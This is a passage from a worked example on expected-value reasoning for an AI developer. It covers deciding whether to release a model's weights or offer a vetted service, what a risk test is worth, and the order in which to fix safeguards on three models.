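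For B, however, a test could change the decision. Its fix pays for itself only if the annual probability of an attack is above about 0.067%, and the range for that probability is 0.005% to 2%.

To see what a test might be worth, suppose B's probability is equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.18%, which gives an average of 0.1%.

1. Without a test, the developer should choose the vetted service. It prevents an average of $45 million of harm a year and costs $30 million, for a net gain of $15 million.
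2. A perfect test would show which probability is right. If it is 0.02%, the service would prevent only $9 million of harm, so the developer should release the weights and gain nothing from the fix. If it is 0.18%, the service would prevent $81 million, for a net gain of $51 million.
3. The average gain with the test is half of $51 million, or $25.5 million. The test is therefore worth up to $10.5 million for each year the decision lasts.

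Withholding the weights during a two-month test would cost about $5 million in lost benefits. A good test could easily be worth that, but one with a result as uncertain as that of the laboratory trial with novices might not be, because it might not change the decision.

#### What the developer should do first

The developer should postpone B's release straight away. This takes one decision and does little harm compared with a mistake that nobody can reverse. The developer can then choose between open weights and a vetted service once the testers have their results.

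That leaves A and C. Suppose the same engineers have to fix both, and the approval rule for C takes one day while the filters for A take 30. If they start with A, C waits 30 days, which costs about $660,000 in expected harm. If they start with C, A waits one day, which costs about $140,000. They should fix C first, although A's expected harm is ten times as large.

The order would change again if the developer had opened A's service to the public. Going back to vetted access would prevent $900 million of expected harm a year, or about $2.5 million a day. If that took only an hour, the developer should do it before the engineers start on C.
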